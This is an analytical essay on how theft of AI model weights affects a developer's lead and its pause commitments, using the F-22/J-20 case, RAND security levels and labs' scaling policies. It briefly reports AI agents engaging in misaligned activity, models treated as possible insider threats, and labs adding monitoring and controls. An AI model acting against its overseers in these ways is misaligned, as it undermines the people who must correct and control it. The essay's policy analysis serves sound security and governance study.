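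Weapons have since become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Even three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch too high can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility.

A country needs specialised factories, test facilities and experienced staff before it can use a stolen design. The Soviets learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but their milling machines weren't accurate enough to copy them.

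The copier also lacks tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. The United States itself once lost such knowledge about a material for its nuclear warheads. When it tried to make the material again, it had few records and most of the experts had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

This kind of knowledge is spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and any one of them could give a rival only a small part of what it needed. Gowadia, for example, mainly helped China with a nozzle.

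### How well the J-20 supports the argument

Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. China began developing it in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. They argue that it remained inferior to the F-22 in several ways:

- **Shape.** Its sides and rear are easier to detect, and the small wings near its nose make it more visible to radar from the front.
- **Engines.** China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The first aircraft flew with weaker ones.
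- **Software.** Chinese media reported problems with the flight controls. Gilli and Gilli infer that the harder software, which combines data from many sensors, must have been further behind.

Copying also seems to have saved little money or time. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that each J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and each F-22 about $143 million. They call this a saving of 14% to 20%, but the saving at those prices is 16% to 30%. Both aircraft took about 20 years to develop.

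The comparison of development times is weaker evidence than it looks. China started with experience building only Soviet combat aircraft designed in the 1950s and 1960s, yet it took about as long as the world's most advanced aircraft industry had. Without foreign help it might have needed much longer, so the theft could have saved China years and still left it behind.

Some of the other evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some, including the evidence about the software, is inferred. All of it dates from 2019 or earlier, and the J-20's faults at that time don't show how long China needed to fix them.

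The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) agrees that Gilli and Gilli's argument is strong for very advanced systems, but objects that they leave out the arms trade, through which much military technology spreads. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that small faults matter a great deal in such machines. For example, an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure isn't good enough for a single-engine fighter.

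*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's view, because most of what a military uses is well short of the frontier. The Y-20, a Chinese transport aircraft resembling the C-17, may be an example. Su Bin's data has been credited with helping its makers, according to *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), a report by the aviation trade publication AIN.

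### Where the argument applies to AI models

Complexity makes an aircraft hard to copy, but a thief can copy a model's weights exactly and run them without understanding what each number does.

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much better to training the next model. A developer learns from failed experiments which data to use, how to combine training methods and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Stolen weights reveal little of this knowledge, and some of it is never written down. A rival has to work it out for itself or hire people who know it.

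How much this slows a rival depends on what it can already do. The leading Chinese labs train models that are within months of the American frontier, so they have far more of the necessary skills than China's aircraft industry had in the late 1990s. The East German evidence also suggests that theft helps most in industries already close to the frontier.

A state with no strong AI lab is closer to Gilli and Gilli's case. It could run a stolen model but would struggle to improve it. Suppose it made only a tenth of a month of progress per calendar month. A leader that was five months ahead after the theft could then pause for 50 months before the state caught up, far longer than the extra year or two that Amodei has discussed. Such a state might do harm with the model, but it would give the leader little reason to avoid a pause.

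Fitting a stolen model into weapons would also take time. Gilli and Gilli expect countries that want to use AI in their weapons to have to invest heavily and go through much trial and error. A rival might have a stolen model answering questions within weeks but still need years to make it fly an aircraft reliably.

One part of their argument is now outdated. They thought AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in design work, so it couldn't replace the missing experience. But AI now helps build AI, so a stolen model, unlike a stolen aircraft, may supply some of the know-how the thief lacks.

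### Why the United States stopped building the F-22

The F-22 entered service in 2005. Four years later Robert Gates, the defence secretary, proposed to end production at 187 aircraft, while some members of Congress from both parties wanted to pay for more. In a speech in Chicago on 16 July 2009, he argued that the United States would have nearly 1,100 F-22s and F-35s by 2020. China, he said, was "projected to have no fifth generation aircraft by 2020", according to the Washington Examiner's *ChiCom Surprise*. (Fifth-generation fighters are the newest kind, which includes the F-22, F-35 and J-20.)

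He had made the same point in June, saying the American edge would last at least another 15 to 20 years. At the time, he expected China to have a few hundred such aircraft by 2025, compared with 1,700 American ones.

But Gates probably had stronger reasons than the lead for ending production. The planned total had been 183 F-22s since 2005, and Congress had since paid for four more. Gates also stressed that money spent on unneeded aircraft wouldn't be available to look after troops or win the wars the country was already fighting, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gates challenges Congress to cut 'excess' military spending*. The forecast about China helped him answer the objection that ending production was dangerous.

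Others doubted that 187 F-22s were enough. The Air Force Association's *AFA Rebuttal to Sec Gates' Speech* (2009) called the number budget-driven and put the military requirement at 243 aircraft for "moderate" risk. The general in charge of the Air Force's combat aircraft thought 187 meant high risk. When lawmakers asked for the analysis behind the figure, a Pentagon spokesman said there was no study, only "work products", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

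Gates prevailed, and production ended in 2011. The case shows that a large lead can make stopping easier to defend. It is much weaker evidence that a lead makes anyone want to stop, because the government had other reasons to end production and had settled on roughly the same number of aircraft years earlier.

### Whether theft explains the mistaken forecast

The J-20 first flew in January 2011, and China put it into service in the autumn of 2017. In April 2009 Gates had cited intelligence that China would field such a fighter in about 2020, roughly three years later than it did.

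| Date | Thefts | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | | China begins work on the J-20 |
| 1999 | China reportedly obtains the wreck of an F-117 | |
| 2003–2005 | Gowadia helps China with a missile nozzle | The F-22 enters service (2005) |
| 2007, 2009, 2011 | Chinese hackers take data on stealth fighters | |
| 2008–2014 | Su Bin directs the theft of aircraft files | |
| July 2009 | | Gates defends ending F-22 production |
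| January 2011 | | The J-20 first flies |
| 2017 | | The J-20 enters service |

Su Bin's group began stealing files 27 months before the J-20 first flew, leaving very little time to influence the design of a new fighter. The 2007 intrusion came earlier, but by then China had been working on the aircraft for about a decade. Material from these thefts could have helped more with later improvements, though the court records don't show that it did.

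There are other explanations for the error. American analysts may have underestimated what China could do by itself, as they had with the first Soviet atomic bomb. China also seems to have put the J-20 into service early. Gilli and Gilli cite anonymous Chinese sources who said China did this because of tensions in the South China Sea, despite the aircraft's shortcomings. If the forecast is read as being about a true equal of the F-22, it might have been about right.

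If theft explained the whole error, it cut the American lead, measured from one fighter's entry into service to the other's, from about 15 years to 12, or by a fifth. That reduction is within the range estimated for the Soviet bomb. However, the analysts may already have allowed for some theft in their forecast, in which case its total effect could have been larger than the error.

Gates didn't change his mind when the J-20 appeared. On his way to Beijing in January 2011, he questioned how stealthy it was and said there would still be a "vast disparity" in the number of such aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Parrack makes a similar argument about the American advantage in computing power.

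That reassurance depends on numbers mattering more than being first. This is a reasonable assumption for fighters, because a few dozen J-20s couldn't win a war on their own, but it would be much less reasonable for an AI model that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

### How far the F-22 decision resembles a pause

Ending production is different from ending research. The United States stopped building the F-22, a finished aircraft, while it continued with the F-35. The closest equivalent in AI would be for a developer to stop adding servers for one model while training its successor. Like delaying a release, this wouldn't shorten the developer's lead.

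Gates's motive for stopping was also different from the one an AI developer would have for a safety pause. Nobody in the dispute feared that the next F-22 would escape human control, and Gates didn't want time to make it safer. A developer that thinks further progress is dangerous might pause with a much smaller lead than Gates thought he had. The hydrogen bomb decision is closer in this respect, since some of the advisers thought the weapon too dangerous to build. The United States went ahead with it anyway.

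The F-22 decision was also hard to reverse, whereas a developer that pauses intends to be able to resume. By 2017, six years after production stopped, the United States still had the designs but no longer had the production line. The Air Force commissioned a study that year of what restarting production would cost. Gilli and Gilli report the estimate as $10 billion, about a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft.

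A developer that paused would keep its weights, code and chips, so it could probably restart much more cheaply than the F-22 line could. But it could lose people, especially if rivals kept working and offered them jobs, and they would take unwritten knowledge with them. The developer would then take longer to resume than it took to stop, and the rivals would learn things they couldn't get from a stolen checkpoint. Pacing carries less of this risk than a full pause because the teams that train new models still have work to do.

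## Security levels and pause conditions in developers' policies

Leading AI developers publish policies on how they will protect their models and when they would stop building stronger ones. The security rules affect which older models a rival could steal, and the pause conditions affect whether a theft would lead to a pause. Anthropic's current policy makes two promises to delay a dangerous model, one of which holds only while the company has a significant lead. A theft that shortened the lead could therefore release Anthropic from that promise.

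### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) created the SL1 to SL5 scale so that companies and governments could discuss the protection of model weights in the same terms. The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and a developer reaches a level when it can probably keep out the matching group. They asked experts which methods of theft each group could carry out, and interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and senior staff at AI companies.

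| Level | Attackers the developer can probably keep out | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
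| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The groups are points on a continuous scale. RAND's estimates of what each group can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a developer at SL5 might still lose its methods. Weights fill terabytes, which gives a developer some chance of noticing when someone copies them, but an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5, says that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

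RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. One obstacle is that customers need constant access to a model over the internet, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

According to Thiergart, SL5 might mean disconnecting systems from the internet and making them far simpler, so that attackers have fewer ways in. Developers would also have to vet staff and suppliers, guard buildings and treat their own AI models as possible insider threats. She thinks SL5 would require coordination between AI companies, cloud companies and the government, and she leaves open whether a developer at SL5 could serve a model to users. A developer that couldn't would have to choose between guarding its older models at SL5 and selling access to them.

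### Where developers stand

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave a similar range.

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, had about 40 members from across the industry. It aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by 2028. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one or two years and was already about three years late.

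Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its security goals but omits details that would help attackers. In May 2026 it postponed an experiment with extreme security from that month to September so that staff could first fix many smaller weaknesses. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

By October the developer had built a prototype of how its main work would look under extreme security. It was running workloads in prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but had not focused on equally strong physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

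Anthropic's roadmap sets a target date of July 2027 for the broader effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering. It also says that the company's models could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have a model well worth stealing several months before it finishes the hardening.

### Which models get the strongest protection

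Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, bases a model's protections on what the model can do. Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons get protections called ASL-3. ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. The protections include misuse filters, access controls and security measures, and Anthropic hopes they will keep model weights safe from most attackers.

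In 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that bypass the filters than through theft. That reasoning leaves out a rival state that wants the model in order to catch up.

An older model gets the same safeguards as the newest if it is dangerous in the same way. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, so the company's most capable models of the past nine months should all have it. A thief would learn little about the frontier from anything older. Smaller, cheaper models may fall below the threshold, but few of them would be better than a leading rival's own models.

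Models under the same rules aren't equally protected, however, because a model that runs on more servers gives thieves more places to try. The rules could also diverge at the next threshold, which Anthropic's policy defines as AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect such models with security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. If it did reach SL4, a model just over the threshold would have that protection, while its predecessor, perhaps three months older and nearly as good, could stay at the lower standard.

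An older model can be nearly as capable as its successor. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily for its own work. Anthropic described that model as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than an earlier one. A thief who took Mythos 5 would therefore have been only a modest step behind, even though it was no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

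Retired models are a smaller problem. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, so old weights will accumulate. But retired models don't need to be instantly available, so a developer can store them offline. The hardest models to guard are those that are no longer the best but still have many customers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security requirements to a model's capabilities in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, models with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity need a matching standard of security. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Under both frameworks, a developer could protect an older model less strictly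 than a newer one if only the newer one had crossed a capability threshold.

### Why guarding only the newest model is not enough

If a developer protects its newest model perfectly but leaves the previous one exposed, its lead after a theft is at most the age of the exposed model plus the time the thief needs to use it, by the earlier formula for how long a developer can pause. The table assumes, as before, a nine-month lead, one month to put a stolen model to use, and a rival that makes one month of progress per month, or 0.53 months if it is short of chips. It also assumes that each new model is ahead of the last by one month of progress for every month between them.

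| A new model every | Lead after the theft (months) | Affordable pause, rival at full speed (months) | Affordable pause, rival short of chips (months) | Models to guard to keep the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| 6 months | 7 | 7 | 13.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 2 months | 3 | 3 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 8 |

A developer that replaces its best model once a year loses none of its lead if the previous model is stolen, because by then the rival has built a better one. If the developer replaces its best model every three months, the same theft eliminates more than half of its lead.

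The calculation suggests guarding every model less than eight months behind the newest. The cut-off is the lead minus the time the thief needs, so a longer lead takes more work to protect. If chip controls lengthened the lead to 18 months, for example, the developer would have to guard each model for 17 months.

Guarding the second-newest model can matter as much as guarding the newest. If a developer with a nine-month lead produces a new model every three months and protects none of them, a thief would take the latest and cut the lead to one month. Strong protection for the newest model raises the lead to four months, protecting the newest two raises it to seven, and protecting the newest three restores all nine. The newest model still deserves priority, because protecting older models does nothing for the lead while a thief can take the newest.

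The table also assumes that the developer brings out models more often without making progress any faster. If the developer's research instead doubles in speed and the gap between models falls from six months to three, each model is as big a step as before. A rival whose research hasn't sped up would then need two months to cover one month of the leader's progress. The four-month lead would last eight months, slightly longer than the seven it would have lasted before. But if the rival also uses AI to speed up its research, perhaps with the model it stole, the leader loses some or all of that benefit.

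If thieves can steal only models that are already on many servers, a developer can also reduce the danger by delaying new releases. If its best widely served model is two months behind its best internal one, a theft leaves it with a three-month lead. Delaying the next release by three months would extend that lead to six months. The delay would reduce revenue but would not slow research.

### When the companies say they would stop

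According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. Neither commitment depended on what rivals were doing.

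Anthropic's promise to pause was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose writer took "significant responsibility" for replacing it, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

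The current version keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
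- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

Anthropic says that in other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing", but it doesn't promise to. The policy also doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant".

The first situation may rarely arise. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). To be confident that nobody else would soon have a similar model, Anthropic would have to be well ahead of OpenAI and Google as well as China.

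OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of a model with "Critical" capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards, regardless of which developer was ahead. But it also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

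Google DeepMind presented its protections as recommendations for the field and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

### What a confirmed theft would trigger

None of these policies makes a theft an automatic reason to stop. What a developer would have to do after a theft depends on how its general rules apply, and under Anthropic's policy the answer has changed since 2025.

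Under the older version of Anthropic's policy, a theft would have been good evidence that security was inadequate. If the stolen model was dangerous enough, Anthropic would have had to fix its security before training or deploying similar models, even if a rival was catching up.

Under the current version, a theft could have the opposite effect. Suppose Anthropic is delaying a model that can automate research because Anthropic is far ahead of everyone else, and a rival steals its previous model. Anthropic may no longer consider its lead significant, in which case its promise to delay would lapse. If the rival stole the new model, it would already have the capability, and the condition for delaying would fail at once.

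A thief would probably also undermine the other promise, which depends on every relevant competitor having strong safety measures. A thief that had removed a model's safeguards wouldn't meet that condition. Anthropic would have to decide for itself whether a rival that stole a model has "developed" it, which is debatable.

The policy does limit this reasoning. Anthropic might argue that continuing adds little danger because a rival already has a copy without safeguards. If that argument played a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, would have to approve the company's published risk assessment. The assessment would have to compare Anthropic's capabilities and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company had done to warn the public. This doesn't prevent a race, but executives couldn't start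 one on those grounds without approval from people outside management.

The public might not hear about the theft quickly. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Stronger models can trigger an earlier update, but the policy has no such rule for thefts. The company may also redact details for security reasons. Some laws or contracts might require faster disclosure.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a theft could be a reason for either more caution or less. It would reveal weak security, which the framework treats as a reason to hold a dangerous model back. But if a rival ran the stolen copy without safeguards, that might count as a change that allows OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards. The framework's condition about overall risk would make that hard to justify, since loosening safeguards does nothing to contain the stolen copy.

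Legislation could require a developer to pause regardless of its lead. Amodei has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He also suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Under such a law, a theft could force a developer to pause until it had repaired its security, even if a foreign rival was close behind. The law would apply to other American developers but not to the thief.

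Anthropic's policy also allows for an agreement between rivals. It says developers would need SL4 mainly against attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Members wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A rival that had recently stolen a model would presumably find it harder to persuade the others that it belonged.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic took three separate steps, which some news reports ran together:

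| Step | Reason Anthropic gave | Effect on its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of its weights and the quality of the model's alignment | Shortens it |
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models | None directly |
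| Delayed full internal use of a frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Shortens it somewhat, because researchers have less use of the model |

The effect of a pause on the developer's lead depends on whether it delays a release or stops progress, as distinguished earlier. Amodei said the pretraining delay could become longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

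This is the closest public example of a developer slowing down because of the risk of theft. It shows that the possibility of theft can be a reason for a short pause while the leader still has something to protect. It doesn't settle how an actual theft changes the incentive to pause, because Anthropic acted to prevent one.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If American companies are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of the leading company's advantage over its nearest American competitor, but only about 15% of a nine-month lead over China. The company may lose less than six weeks of its lead, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

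One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that someone would probably expose it. A third thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, in which case Anthropic's delay may have lost it little ground to its main American rival.

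OpenAI's pauses were less voluntary. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. After the July attack and similar incidents, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In late September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

Parrack uses these setbacks to argue that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all, because a steadier developer would avoid some of them. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI's experience shows only that accidents cause delays, not that a slower OpenAI would have had fewer accidents or saved enough time to make up for its slower pace.

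Neither company said that a rival had stolen a model. Their stated reasons were dangerous behaviour by their own models, misuse by customers, and the need for better security before the next generation.

### Securing models before or after a theft

Parrack also argues for pacing because it gives American developers time to protect themselves. Leading developers are not on track to withstand a state's attempts to steal their models. Thiergart's estimates and Anthropic's own dates support this, since the models most worth stealing may arrive before strong security is in place.

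Suppose a leading developer is nine months ahead of a rival that makes a month of progress each month. The leader could build a critical model in six months, but needs nine months to secure it properly. If it works at two-thirds speed, the model and its security will both be ready in nine months, and its lead will shrink to six months. If it works at full speed instead, it keeps its nine-month lead unless someone steals the new model, which would cut the lead to about one month.

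Judged only by the length of the lead, pacing is better if the chance of that theft is above about 38%. If the thief could get only a checkpoint four months behind the leader's best, racing would leave the leader five months ahead after a theft, and the chance would have to exceed 75% for pacing to be better. The risk to older models alone is therefore a much weaker reason to slow down than the risk to the next model. If the rival is short of chips, the lead still grows by about a month during the nine months of pacing.

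These figures don't include any safety benefit from the extra time. They also depend on the new security working, which is uncertain against a state that makes the theft a top priority.

Strict security can slow research permanently as well. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of information common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Many of their technical staff aren't American citizens, and government clearances take too long. She suggests new ways of vetting people instead, and incentives such as cheaper power for companies that reach a high security level.

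Anthropic is measuring how much strict security slows its research but has published no figure in its roadmap. If strict security made research 10% slower, the leader would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. It would then take 40 months to lose as much as it would from one theft of the four-month-old checkpoint in the earlier example. If research were 20% slower, it would take 20 months. A developer that already wants to go slower than it could has less to lose, because the slowdown from security counts towards the slowdown it wants.

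Security added after a theft protects only what the developer builds next, and it may encourage the developer to race, as in the earlier scenario where a government secures a lab too late. Security built before a theft may also somewhat encourage racing if the developer expects to keep its gains, but it preserves the lead that makes a long pause possible.

A theft may also expose the victim to sabotage. Thiergart expects rivals to have much stronger reasons to sabotage each other when they are nearly level and AI is doing much of the research, because the target might never recover the lost time. If a stolen model brings a rival level, the leader has to protect its training data and data centres from damage as well as its weights from copying. A leader that puts off this work until after the theft would have the least time to do it.
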